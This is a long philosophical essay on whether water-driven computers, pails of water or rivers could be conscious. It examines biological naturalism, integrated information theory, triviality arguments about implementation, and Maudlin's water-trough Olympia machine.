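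The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), argues that computation isn't sufficient for consciousness, which he thinks depends on our nature as living organisms. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block separates a computational role from the biological mechanism that fills it, and argues that computationalists have neglected the possibility that the mechanism is necessary for consciousness. The plant fills the same roles as the neurons with a different mechanism, so if the biological mechanism is necessary, the plant may feel nothing.

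The most definite proposal about which feature of life matters is autopoiesis, or self-creation. An autopoietic system continually remakes its parts, keeps itself going, and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Living things do this down to their molecules. Schwitzgebel names Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson as the main defenders of the claim that consciousness requires autopoiesis. The claim is appealing partly because things can go well or badly for such a system, which gives it something like a point of view.

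The plant as described fails this test because it relies on engineers to fix its leaks, not because it runs on water. Schwitzgebel describes a robot that finds its own energy, makes replacement parts and repairs its shell, and argues that it meets the minimal criteria for autopoiesis. A waterworks could meet them too if it detected its own leaks and moulded its own pipes. If minimal autopoiesis is enough, adding a repair shop could make a plant that felt nothing start to feel a toothache, even though the part that copies the brain hadn't changed. If consciousness instead requires remaking one's own molecules, defenders of the proposal need to explain why, and Schwitzgebel finds that they haven't yet given a developed argument even for the general claim that consciousness requires autopoiesis.

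A critic of water minds doesn't need to go as far as saying that pain *is* a brain state. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, works out the least that such a critic has to claim. He calls it the biological requirement: given the laws of nature, nothing has an experience unless it has some biological state. This is weaker than several more familiar views:

- **Biological reductionism:** every experience is identical to a biological state.
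- **Biological supervenience:** every experience has a biological base, a state that is enough by itself, given the laws of nature, to produce it.
- **Hybrid views:** the base is partly biological and partly something else, such as a functional role or a relation to the outside world.
- **Tethering views:** the base isn't biological, but the laws of nature allow it to occur only alongside biological states. For example, it might be a functional state that only a living brain could get into.

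The plant has no experiences on any of these views, so refuting the first, which textbooks usually discuss, does little to show that the plant has experiences. Saad also shows that brain scans provide less evidence on the issue than one might expect. Suppose scientists found a neural state that was present in people exactly when they were conscious. Those people might also be in a certain functional state at exactly those times, and the plant could share that functional state.

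Saad doesn't defend the requirement, and anyone who does would have to specify what kind of living cells a mind needs. Pond weed growing in the troughs would add living cells to the water computer, but presumably not the kind that could help it feel pain.

Schwitzgebel argues against making the requirement too specific. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and it would be surprising if only Earth had conscious beings, or if conscious beings elsewhere shared our biology in fine detail. He imagines, for example, a society of spaceship builders whose bodies work by hydraulics. If they planned, talked and cooperated as we do, it would be self-centred to deny that they were conscious. So consciousness probably doesn't require neurons exactly like ours, and moving fluid doesn't obviously rule it out. But his hydraulic aliens are alive, unlike the plant, and Schwitzgebel accepts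 that conscious beings everywhere might share some feature that computers lack.

### Loops and the unrolled river

A water computer could also lack consciousness for a reason that has nothing to do with life. According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain one another as a single whole. Φ (phi) measures this. To calculate it, one imagines cutting the influence of one part of the system on the rest, and finds the cut that makes the least difference to how the system's present state constrains its past and future. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system as a whole has no experience.

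The two NAND gates that store a 1 or a 0 in a water computer are a simple example of integration. Each gate's output feeds the other, so a cut in either direction stops the pair from holding its value. The unrolled river has no such loops, because it uses every gate once and only runs downhill. Its lower part never influences its upper part, so a cut that blocks influence in that direction changes nothing, and Φ is zero. A pumped machine and a river could therefore do the same calculation and give the same answer, yet on this theory the machine might be conscious while the river certainly would not be.

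The theory doesn't favour neurons over pipes, because only the pattern of physical influence matters. But that pattern can differ between two machines that run the same program. Schwitzgebel explains that, on this theory, an ordinary computer would probably contain many small pockets of slight consciousness and no large one, because designers build it from separate modules that pass each other finished results. A water computer that saved space by reusing the same gates for one neuron after another would have a similar problem. The plant has a separate unit for every neuron and brain-like connections between them, so it has a better chance of being conscious as a whole, although calculating Φ for anything that size is infeasible.

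Chalmers's argument doesn't straightforwardly show that the river is conscious either. His principle applies to systems whose parts correspond one to one, but in the river a different part plays a given neuron's role at every tick. One could try to extend the argument by replacing each neuron with a long series of devices, each of which works for one tick and passes its state to the next. The person's reports would still not change. If that extension is sound, either integrated information theory is wrong about the river or people can be badly wrong about their own pain.

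*The Unfolding Argument* (2019), by Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog, bases an objection on the same contrast. Researchers learn what people experience from what those people say and do. Any network with loops has a loop-free equivalent that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited time. The loop-free network would therefore give the same reports in every experiment, although its Φ is zero. If its reports count as evidence, the theory is false. If they don't, no experiment of this kind can test what the theory implies about loops, which puts the theory outside science.

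Defenders of the theory, among them Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun in 2020, reject the assumption that systems with the same inputs and outputs should get the same verdict on consciousness. They propose to start from human experience, test the theory on human brains, where there is good reason to trust reports, and then apply it to systems whose reports are in doubt. They can cite the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons but has few of the loops found in the cortex. People who lose it remain conscious.

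This fairly answers the objection that the theory is untestable, but it helps less in deciding whether the river could have a mind. The cerebellum differs from the cortex in what it computes as well as in how its neurons are connected, so a computationalist can also explain the result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a system that performed the cortex's computation without its loops, but the two sides would disagree about whether to trust that system's reports.

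The theory also has odd consequences for waterworks. Schwitzgebel notes that, under the theory, a large enough flat grid of the right logic gates can have any degree of consciousness, even if it does nothing intelligent. The theory also implies that a system loses its consciousness when it becomes part of a larger, more integrated system. So connecting the plant to a bigger waterworks could apparently end the plant's mind, even before the connection affected any of its valves.

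### Whether any evidence could decide

Searle once wrote that water pipes evidently lack the brain's causal powers, but he called this an empirical claim. Block, who shares much of Searle's outlook, asks how anyone would test it. He calls the difficulty of testing it the harder problem of consciousness, to distinguish it from the hard problem of explaining why a given brain process feels the way it does.

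Block's example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Block stipulates that Data matches human beings in every causal relation between mental states and behaviour that common sense recognises, but has nothing physical in common with us that could explain a shared experience. The match is some reason to think that Data is conscious. Discovering that he is built quite differently cancels that reason, but doesn't justify concluding that he feels nothing. Block claims that we lack evidence either way and have no idea what such evidence would look like. Any science of consciousness has to start from human beings and creatures that resemble them, and it is unclear how its results could extend to creatures that don't. Searle suggested in conversation that if he were the device, he would know. Block replied that this doesn't make the matter testable in any ordinary sense.

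The plant is a somewhat easier case than Data. Data matches us only in the ways common sense knows about, while the plant copies the brain neuron by neuron, so their shared computation could be the basis of a shared toothache. But a brain always has its computation, chemistry and loops together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a toothache depends on. Experimenters can alter them in a living person only within narrow limits, and if they went further, they would have to decide whether to believe the altered person's reports.

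Block allows that someone may one day think of a test. Schwitzgebel expects the uncertainty to last for decades, but he thinks some comparisons are possible in the meantime. A system with all the features that the leading theories favour is more likely to be conscious than a system with none of them, unless those theories are all completely mistaken. The plant does well by that standard because it has whatever functional features the brain had, along with the brain's loops, though it isn't alive. The river isn't alive and has no loops, so by the same standard it is less likely than the plant to feel anything.

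## Which bodies of water would count as running a mind

Engineers built the plant and the river to compute. A computationalist who thinks they have minds must also explain why a puddle doesn't. The answer depends on implementation, the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that it actually performs. If that relation is too easy to satisfy, every puddle would have a mind.

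### Hinckfuss's pail

At a philosophy conference in 1978, Ian Hinckfuss described a pail of spring water standing in the sun. Currents rise and sink in the water, bacteria breed, and countless molecules collide. Hinckfuss suggested that all this activity might briefly match the functional organisation of a human being. A functionalist would then have to say that the pail was briefly thinking and feeling.

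William Lycan, who put the example into print in 1981, took its point to be that the molecules might fall into the right organisation by chance. A functionalist can accept that. If a match required only a thousand two-way choices to come out right, the odds against it would be about 10³⁰¹ to one, and matching a brain would require vastly more choices. If the water ever did match one, there would be a mind in the pail for a moment, but this is too unlikely to worry about when emptying a pail.

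Putnam and Searle argued that almost any object already implements almost any computation. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* observes that, if so, buckets of water and possibly even stones could sustain human mental states. Philosophers call this a triviality argument because, if it were right, saying that something computes would be trivial.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam later rejected his own machine-table view of the mind. In a 1988 book, he offered a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states. Chalmers goes through the proof using a rock as the example in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

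Putnam divides seven minutes of the rock's existence into one-minute stages. Radiation from outside constantly affects the rock, so he assumes that it is never in the same total state twice. He then takes a machine that alternates between states A and B. He defines A as any state the rock is in during the odd-numbered minutes, and B as any state it is in during the even-numbered ones. Under these definitions, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. Searle similarly said that the wall behind him implemented the word-processing program WordStar under the right interpretation.

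A pail of water would do just as well. Suppose that it passes through four total states in four seconds, while some machine goes through A, B, A, C:

| Second | Water | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w1 | A |
| 2 | w2 | B |
| 3 | w3 | A |
| 4 | w4 | C |

If we define A as "w1 or w3", B as "w2" and C as "w4", the pail has gone through the same sequence of states as the machine. A longer run only requires a longer list of definitions, so we could use the same method to find the plant's afternoon of toothache in the pail.

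If this is all that implementation takes, computationalism can't help the landowner decide what to do, because no action would be better or worse than any other for the minds in the water. The plant would have a toothache, but so would the pail and the water in the ditch after someone had opened the drains. Under a different list, each of them would be feeling pleasure instead. Minds would be created and destroyed whether the landowner disturbed the water or left it alone.

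### What the pail cannot do

The list is flawed because someone wrote it after the fact, by looking up what the water and the machine did, and it doesn't cover what would have happened otherwise. In the run above, A leads to B once and to C once, so what comes next must depend on something besides the machine's state. Suppose it depends on an input, such as a knock on the side of the pail. From A, the machine goes to C if there is a knock and to B if there isn't. From B, it goes to A either way. In the actual run, the only knock came in the third second. If there had been one in the first second, the machine would have gone straight to C, but the water would have sloshed into some other state, w5, which isn't on the list and would count as C only if someone then decided that it did.

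Chalmers therefore requires what he calls strong conditionals. For every transition in the machine table, including those the actual run never used, the system would have to go into the second state if it were in the first and received the input. This must hold however the system got into the first state, and it mustn't depend on its surroundings happening to be right. Putnam's rock fails because slightly different weather could have sent it into a different series of states, and because nothing in the rock corresponds to the transitions the run never used.

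Strong conditionals are not enough on their own. Some objects contain a clock (a part that reliably passes through a series of different states) and a dial (a part that stays at whatever setting it is given, such as a scratch on a rock). Chalmers proves that any object with both implements every automaton that has no inputs. One dial setting covers the actual run, another covers a run starting from a different state, and so on until every state is covered. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each of their states can lead to only one other. He says a videotape of his life could also go through the right series of states, but would not be a cognitive system.

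Adding inputs makes the trick harder, but it still works if the object keeps a record of every input. The object then ends up in a different state after each possible series of inputs, and the list can assign all of those states in advance. Chalmers compares a device that always prints zero with one that computes whether a number is prime and then prints zero either way. Given a dial and a record of its inputs, the first device would count as implementing the second.

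His solution is to describe minds with combinatorial-state automata, whose states have parts. A state is a list of values [S¹, S², … Sⁿ], and the rules say how each value at the next step depends on the present values and the input. A physical system implements such an automaton if:

- it divides into n separate regions, one for each value;
- the states of each region map onto the possible values of its part;
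- for every transition in the rules, if the regions were in states that map onto the old values and the system received the matching input, this would cause them to enter states that map onto the new values and to produce the matching output.

One simple automaton has two parts, X and Y, each either 1 or 0. At every step, X takes Y's old value and Y takes the opposite of X's old value. Starting from (1, 1), it goes to (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and back to (1, 1). An engineer could build it from two troughs, with a float in each that controls the valves on the other.

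Now try to find it in the pail. Over four seconds, the top half of the water passes through states t1 to t4 and the bottom half through b1 to b4. A list can make the run come out right:

| Half of the pail | Counts as 1 | Counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top (X) | t1, t2 | t3, t4 |
| Bottom (Y) | b1, b4 | b2, b3 |

But the halves can combine in sixteen ways, and only four of these occurred in the run. If the top were in t1 while the bottom was in b2, this would count as (1, 0) under the list, and the rules would require the top to go to t3 or t4. In the actual run, t1 led to t2, and we have no reason to think that changing the bottom half would redirect the top half as the rules require. In the trough machine, changing Y would redirect X as required, because Y's float controls X's valve.

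A fake could still pass if every region kept a record of the past states of all the others, but the records would grow exponentially. With three parts, each record triples in length at every step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after a hundred steps. With a hundred billion parts, as in the plant, each record would be 10⁸⁸ times longer after only eight steps, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

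Chalmers is not fully satisfied with the definition, because he thinks that even an impossibly large fake shouldn't count. He suggests also requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move stored values from place to place. Still, the definition separates the cases that matter to the landowner. A pail is very unlikely to pass. The plant passes because it has a unit for every neuron, and each unit would have responded correctly to signals it never received that afternoon.

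### Far-fetched states and the waterfall

Many people's first objection to Putnam is that "w1 or w3" isn't a real state of the water. The conditions of a trough grouped under "above the float" have something in common, while w1 and w3 are related only because someone listed them together. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could exclude such groupings. The line would have to be objective if it is an objective matter whether something has a mind.

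The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted by Brian Tomasik in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, proposes that, among systems with the right inputs and outputs, some realise a given organisation more naturally than others. Treating naturalness as a matter of degree limits the far-fetched groupings without banning them outright. But Tomasik notes that some tests of naturalness may bring back the physical preferences that functionalism was supposed to avoid. Checking whether all "full" troughs have water above the same mark is harmless, but a test that favoured states physically resembling those of neurons would count against every water computer, however it worked.

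The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers a different test, based on how much computation an interpretation requires. A waterfall's motions can be matched to the steps of a chess program, so someone might claim that the waterfall plays chess. To use it, a player would have to translate the position on the board into some condition of the water, let the water fall, and translate the result back into a move. Aaronson conjectures that any program that chooses good moves with the waterfall's help could be replaced by one that does equally well without it, using about as much time and memory. If so, the translation, rather than the waterfall, computes the moves.

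David Manheim, in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, makes the same point with whole numbers. Anyone can match the first step of a computation to 1, the second to 2, and so on, but to write the list they must already have run the computation somewhere else. He adds that matching numbers to every possible computation would require solving the halting problem, which means determining in advance whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in general. The halting problem matters less here because the list for the pail only needs to cover an afternoon of toothache, which has a finite number of steps.

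By Aaronson's test, the plant computes. An operator could set its starting valves and read its output troughs with simple rules, and without the plant they would have to simulate a hundred billion neurons some other way. The test explains well why a waterfall is not useful as a chess computer, but it is less clear that it settles which objects have minds. A commenter on Manheim's post objected that the list is inert once written, so if a mind is a physical process, that process must happen in the object, not in the list. Manheim replied that the computation happened when someone made the list. Another commenter thought that Manheim had ruled out some interpretations without showing how to find the correct one. Both commenters have a point, because Aaronson's test measures how useful an object is to an outsider, and a toothache need not be useful to anyone. But the test does remove the main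 reason to believe that the pail has a toothache, which was that somebody could produce a list.

### Whether untaken paths can matter to experience

Chalmers avoids the conclusion that a pail of water runs a mind by making implementation depend on what the system would have done in circumstances that never arose. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), following the philosopher Colin Klein, explains that this is awkward because whether a system is conscious presumably depends only on what actually happens.

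Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, turns this into an argument against computationalism, building on a reply to Chalmers that he had called *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He doesn't claim that a cup of tea implements every automaton. He claims only that, over a limited time, it can match the states that a given machine goes through on one known input. Once the input is known, an instruction such as "if there is a knock, go to C; otherwise go to B" shrinks to "go to B", and the whole branching program becomes a single line of steps. The list has to match only that line, so the explosion that Chalmers calculated never starts. The argument then runs:

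1. Suppose that a robot feels happy purely because it is running a certain program on a certain input.
2. With the input fixed, the robot passes through one forced series of states.
3. A cup of tea also passes through a forced series of states, which a list can match to the robot's.
4. So the tea is happy too, and so is everything else.
5. That is incredible, so the supposition is false.

One objection is that the list is drawn up after the fact. Bishop answers with a robot that runs twice from the same starting state on the same input. Everyone knows the input before the second run, and it would be odd if that knowledge changed what the robot felt. He is right about that, but it doesn't show that the list describes anything in the tea.

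Another objection is that the tea would have failed on any other input. In reply, Bishop imagines a robot that runs the full program and reports seeing a red square. Engineers then build a series of robots, each with one more branching instruction replaced by the branch that the robot actually takes. All of them go through the same steps when they see the square. If the last one has no experience of red, then removing instructions that the robot was never going to reach has changed what it experienced. Bishop's argument against Chalmers's condition uses a series of small replacements, as did Chalmers's argument that silicon and water could feel.

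Tomasik shares the worry and illustrates it with an ordinary program. Someone who knows its input in advance can write those values into the code and delete every branch that won't run. The shortened program performs nearly the same operations as the original, so it seems strange to call it less conscious.

Chalmers would say that a cognitive system differs from a wind-up toy in being sensitive to different inputs. This is convincing for abilities. A person who gives one correct answer in Chinese by luck doesn't understand Chinese, because they would have failed the next question. Bishop accepts that recognising a string of symbols requires getting other strings right too, but he sees no such requirement for having an experience. An experience such as a toothache is not obviously an ability to do anything.

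A computationalist can accept that the shortened robot sees red and still deny that the tea is happy. In the shortened program, stored values still act on one another in the order the original program prescribed, whereas no part of the tea plays the role of a stored value, and only the list connects one state with the next. But this position needs an account of one part acting on another that isn't just a claim about what would have happened if the first part had been different. Chalmers's definition doesn't supply that account, because its third condition is a counterfactual.

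The philosopher Gary Bartlett argues that computational theories of experience therefore face a dilemma. If they don't require a system to be sensitive to its inputs, rocks and pails of water compute whatever minds compute. If they do require it, experience depends on more than the physical activity actually taking place, which many people find just as hard to believe. Maudlin's water-trough machine illustrates the second problem, because the parts that would let it respond to different inputs never move.

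### Whether computation needs an interpreter

Several papers from 2026 revive Searle's view that computation exists only relative to an observer. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that symbolic computation is a description, not a physical process, and that it depends on a "mapmaker", a being with experiences who divides continuous physical changes into a finite set of meaningful states. If computation needs an experiencing mapmaker, it can't produce experience in the first place. Lerchner doesn't conclude that only living things can be conscious, but he argues that if an artificial system were conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution, not its program.

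A water-driven gate is an AND gate only if a running stream stands for 1. If a dry pipe stands for 1 instead, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same gate is an OR gate. Nothing in the pipes determines which description is correct. A theory that required AND gates in particular for a toothache would therefore make pain depend on a labelling convention.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels are up to the observer but deny that implementation is. Engineers choose to call a certain voltage in a transistor "1", for example, but the label doesn't make the transistor switch. In the same way, colliding streams fall into the cup whatever anyone calls them. Ma and Kanai set two necessary conditions on any computational property that could matter to consciousness. It must stay the same when someone relabels the system's variables without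 changing its structure, and it must consist in parts that constrain one another in a way that intervening on them reveals. Being an AND gate fails the first condition, but the pattern of influence common to the AND and OR descriptions meets it.

They separate three kinds of choice that a scientist makes in describing a system:

| Choice | Example in a water computer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
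| Labels | Whether "full" means 1 or 0 | Convention |
| Variables and boundaries | Whether to measure water level or temperature | Whether the resulting predictions hold up when someone intervenes |
| Level of detail | Whether to describe molecules, troughs or groups of troughs | The system's own dynamics |

They hold that any property that bears on consciousness must belong to the last row, given a sensible choice in the middle row. They leave open which of these properties matter. They also deny that sharing a machine table is enough for sharing a mind, and admit that some readers may not consider their position computational functionalism.

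Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, think that no such repair can work. They argue that if two different systems implement the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type that includes both. Requiring the right causal structure narrows the type, but the type is still abstract and somebody still has to decide which systems belong to it, so the computation is only a map of the mechanism, even if it is a good one. They conclude that consciousness depends on metabolism and self-maintenance, and remark that water rolling stones downhill isn't an agent, however precisely its motion is described.

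This is too quick an inference from how people describe a system to what properties it has. Biologists choose to describe the heart as a pump, and "pump" is an abstract type that also covers machines, but hearts moved blood before there were any biologists. Likewise, lifting the float in a trough opens the valve it controls, whether or not anyone describes it. Bishop and Nasuto's own proposal is open to the same objection, since "metabolism" also covers many physically different systems and somebody has to decide which ones count. They may still be right that causal organisation isn't enough for experience, but they would need an argument that doesn't rest on the need for a describer.

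### Minds by degrees

Chalmers, Lerchner, and Ma and Kanai disagree about what computation is, but they all treat whether a pail of water feels pain as a matter of fact. Tomasik instead holds that there is only physics, and that people attribute consciousness to some physical systems much as they call some things tables. Any large block of wood contains the shape of a table if one mentally carves away the rest, but nobody concludes that being a table has nothing to do with shape. Some things are more natural to see as tables than others, and he thinks the same is true of minds.

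His proposal is therefore to consider every interpretation of a system at once and to give each one a weight. If c(p, i) is the computation that physical system p performs under interpretation i, V is the moral value of that computation and w is the weight of the interpretation, then

moral value of p = Σ V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i)

where the sum runs over all interpretations and the weights for any one system add up to 1. An interpretation gets more weight if it is simple, if the physical steps are reliable and if the system would have behaved correctly on other inputs. Because he shares Bishop's worry, he is reluctant to give an interpretation no weight at all just because it fails on other inputs.

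One way to measure simplicity is by the length K, in bits, of the shortest program that translates a physical description of the system into a description of the computation. The weight can then be made proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, which gives the pail almost no weight. The pail holds no record of how the person's brain was wired, so a translation from the pail's water to the person's toothache would have to include the wiring itself. Even at one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, and assuming that the wiring can't be greatly compressed, the weight would be around 2 to the power of minus a hundred trillion. The oceans hold about 10²⁰ pails of water, and their combined weight under this measure would still be practically zero.

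The same formula could make the plant's toothache hardly count. Suppose that it takes 1,000 bits to specify how to read the plant's troughs as a brain, but only ten to read the plant as a machine that changes state once, at noon. The noon reading would then get about 10²⁹⁸ times as much weight. Tomasik sees that simplicity favours trivial computations. He considers also rewarding interpretations that predict more of the system's physical detail, but notes that the best interpretation might then be the laws of physics themselves, which contain no toothaches as such. Someone has to choose the weights, and he regards this as an ethical choice.

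Anyone who thinks that a toothache either is or isn't occurring will find this unsatisfactory, since whether someone is in pain doesn't seem to depend on the weights other people choose. But an all-or-nothing view has difficulties with imperfect machines. If one valve among billions would have stuck on an input that never came, the plant doesn't strictly implement the automaton its designers intended. Chalmers allows that a transition may need to hold only in "most" situations, but he doesn't say how many. He could also say that the faulty plant implements a slightly different automaton, which might also be enough for a mind. Tomasik can lower the weight slightly, but he then has to explain whether this means that the toothache is slightly milder or that the same toothache counts for slightly less.

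The two approaches also disagree about systems that run more than one computation. Chalmers expects a computer running two suitable programs at once to have two minds. Shagrir argues against the thesis of computational sufficiency from cases where one system implements the computations of different minds at once. Under Tomasik's formula, two separate interpretations would share a total weight of 1, unless a third interpretation treated both programs as one larger computation with their combined value.

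For the landowner, both approaches give the plant a far stronger claim than a pail of water merely interpreted as having the same person's toothache. They differ about other water. Under Chalmers's definition, a puddle implements only simple automata, and if these are too simple for a mind, puddles can be ignored. Under Tomasik's approach, simple computations happen everywhere, and each may have a tiny value but a high weight. He takes seriously the possibility that together they matter more than all human and animal minds.

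## Maudlin's water-trough machine and the parts that never move

During any one run, much of a computer does nothing, because many of its parts are there for inputs that don't arrive. Maudlin's argument against computationalism is about those parts. He asks how little physical activity a machine needs to run a program that supposedly produces a toothache. He then designs a machine in which hardly anything happens.

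Unlike Putnam's argument about the rock, Maudlin's doesn't rely on far-fetched interpretations. Klein, in *Computation, Consciousness, and "Computation and Consciousness"*, points out that Maudlin assumes counterfactual conditions are enough to stop rocks and pails from computing everything. Maudlin argues against the narrower claim that some Turing machine can be conscious.

Maudlin also requires physical differences between states and physical activity in every transition. Otherwise, someone could define one state of a rock as "sitting on the table from 12:00 to 12:01" and the next as "sitting on the table from 12:01 to 12:02", and the rock would count as changing state without changing at all.

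### Klara

Maudlin starts with Klara, a machine that already runs the program. He imagines it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system, though any material would do. Klara is a Turing machine, so its tape is a row of numbered locations that each hold a 1 or a 0. Each location is a water trough, full for 1 and empty for 0. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and changes it by filling it or opening its drain. Suppose that running the program on a certain starting tape produces a toothache. A computationalist would accept that some program and tape do this.

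An engineer can rearrange the troughs without affecting the computation, provided that Klara has a map of where each one now stands. The engineer can also give one location two troughs in different places, joined by a pipe so that they fill and empty together. With these two changes, the engineer can line up the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during the toothache. Wherever Klara would return to an earlier location, a second trough for that location comes next in the row. Klara still works out every move and consults its map, but its read/write head now moves one trough to the right at each step.

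### Olympia

Maudlin replaces Klara with a much simpler device, an armature (a mechanical arm) that travels along the row of troughs once from left to right. A hose on the arm fills the troughs that need filling, and barriers divert the water from the others. Where a trough needs emptying, the arm knocks a rod that opens the drain. The arm makes every change to the tape that Klara would have made, in the same order.

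But the arm isn't running Klara's program, because it would do the same things whatever the troughs contained. At most it computes a constant function, which gives the same output for every input, so it couldn't respond correctly to a different tape.

Maudlin adds that ability with machinery that stays still. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the level the water will have when the arm arrives during the toothache run. The arm releases the latch as it reaches the trough. The float stays still if the water is at the expected level, but otherwise it rises or falls and pulls a chain connected to a complete copy of Klara. A block of wood jams the copy's gears in the state that the original would have been in at that point. The pull removes the block, the copy takes over, and another chain stops the arm. One more copy at the end of the row carries on after the arm has finished, so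 a run of n steps needs n + 1 copies.

Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia, after the mechanical woman in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. Olympia is in a given state of the program if an unblocked Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing over the trough that corresponds to it. Under this definition, Olympia goes through the right states and makes the right changes on every possible tape. According to Maudlin, being programmed with Klara's program requires nothing more.

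*Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* (Scurfield 2005) describes a variant that replaces the standby copies of Klara with standby arms, each prepared for one alternative path. Each of those arms would need standby arms of its own, so after a hundred steps there could be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ arms, or about 10³⁰, where Maudlin needs 101 Klaras. The variant is also easier for a computationalist to dismiss, because it resembles the giant lookup table, with every response prepared in advance. Maudlin's version instead has a fully working Klara ready for every departure from the expected tape.

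### A run over four troughs

A real toothache would take an enormous number of steps, but four are enough to show how the machine works. Suppose Klara visits location 5, moves right to 6, returns to 5 and then moves left to 4. The engineer sets out four troughs in that order and connects the first and third with a pipe, since both represent location 5.

| Trough in the row | Location | Water when the arm arrives | Float | What the arm does |
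|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | Full | Already up | Knocks the rod and empties it |
| Second | 6 | Empty | Already down | Fills it |
| Third | 5 | Empty | Already down | Fills it |
| Fourth | 4 | Full | Already up | Leaves it alone |

At the first trough, the arm releases the float, which stays up because the trough is full. The latch closes again before the drain opens, so the falling water doesn't pull the chain. The third trough also empties, through the pipe connecting it to the first. Its latch had been holding its float down underwater, so the float is already in the right place when the arm arrives. When the arm refills the third trough, water flows back through the pipe into the first.

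Five copies of Klara stand beside the row with their chains slack, and none moves before the arm has finished. Only the arm, the water, the latches and the drain move.

If location 6 had been full, the second float would have risen when the arm released it. The second copy of Klara would then have started in the state the program requires on reaching location 6, and the arm would have stopped. In the actual run, that copy does nothing.

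### Three claims that cannot all be true

Maudlin argues that Olympia makes three claims inconsistent:

- **Sufficiency:** for any kind of experience, there is a program, a tape and a sequence of steps such that every machine that performs those steps, by running that program on that tape, has the experience while it does so.
- **Necessity:** nothing has an experience unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
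- **Supervenience:** two physical systems that engage in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period.

Sufficiency implies that Olympia has a toothache while the arm crosses the troughs. If we then disconnect all the copies of Klara and run the arm again, necessity implies that there is no toothache, because the arm alone computes nothing except perhaps a constant function. But the physical activity was the same in both runs, so supervenience implies that the experience was the same too.

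A computationalist can't give up sufficiency, because it is the view's central claim. Giving up necessity means accepting that a hose on a moving arm can be in pain, because the other two claims together still imply that the arm alone has a toothache. Chalmers's thesis of computational sufficiency doesn't include necessity, but a computationalist who gives it up would find it hard to explain why the computation had ever mattered.

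Evidence supports the third claim. People can often say when an experience happened, for example that a toothache came on at 12:05, and doctors can cause pains and visual experiences at a particular time by stimulating parts of the brain. Recordings of brain activity also match the kind of mental activity going on at the time. Maudlin adds that a pain exists entirely in being felt, unlike a skill, which someone can have without using it. If an object has no causal contact with a system, it is hard to see how its presence could affect what the system is feeling.

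### The second block and the rusting chain

A computationalist might reply that the physical activity was not the same in the two runs, because different things would have happened if the tape had been different. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. If someone removes pins that the ball never comes near on a particular launch, the ball would take a different path on some other launches. But repeating that launch sends the ball along the same path as before, and a physicist would explain it in the same way. So a difference in what would have happened need not be a difference in what physically happens.

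Maudlin offers two cases in which almost nothing changes, for readers who still worry that removing machinery as big as several solar systems must make some difference.

In the argument by addition, someone slides a thin metal plate between the stationary gears of each Klara, without touching them. If a chain pulled out the wooden block, the gears would now jam against the plate. Olympia could no longer respond correctly to a different tape, so it no longer runs the program. On the computationalist's account, the next run involves no toothache, although the plates have exerted no force on anything.

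In the argument by subtraction, the chains slowly rust over many runs. At first they could pull out the blocks, and later they would snap if pulled. Nothing noticeable happens when they pass that point, and the arm works as it always did. But the computationalist has to say that the toothache no longer accompanies each run.

Maudlin makes the same point about brains. If an instrument recorded the firing of every neuron, and two recordings from one person matched exactly, researchers would conclude that the person's experience was the same both times. According to Maudlin, a computationalist must first check whether anyone has cut a connection in the meantime, even one between neurons that played no part in the recorded activity. A computationalist can reasonably answer that a brain with one connection missing performs a slightly different computation that is also enough for a mind. That answer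 doesn't help with Olympia, because when the plates are in place, no backup works and only the arm is left.

### An unused part and a toothache

Maudlin draws no moral conclusions from the plates and chains, but some follow. If pain matters morally and computationalism is true in the form he attacks, sliding in the plates while Olympia has a toothache is an act of mercy, because it ends the pain as completely as stopping the machine would. The plates would also end any pleasant experience Olympia was having. A caretaker who neglects the chains could end a lifetime of experience, and nobody watching would have any reason to intervene, because the arm would keep moving and the tape would still come out right.

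The forum post *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity* raises the similar question of whether removing a brain's unused neurons during torture could "turn off the lights". The writer is reluctant to accept that it could, but also finds the idea of tortured walls weird and unsettling. The writer suggests that this reluctance may be only a physical intuition that we should give up, since "spooky action at a distance" turned out to be real.

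There are reasons to accept the strange result. A strong chain and a rusted one differ physically, so the result doesn't imply that experience can change without a physical change. In ordinary life, what a brain does hardly ever varies independently of what it would have done in other circumstances, so our intuitions about the plates come from cases where the question didn't arise. Integrated information theory also has this problem, because it distinguishes a silent neuron that could have fired from one that couldn't. On that theory, disabling a neuron that was going to stay silent anyway can change the experience.

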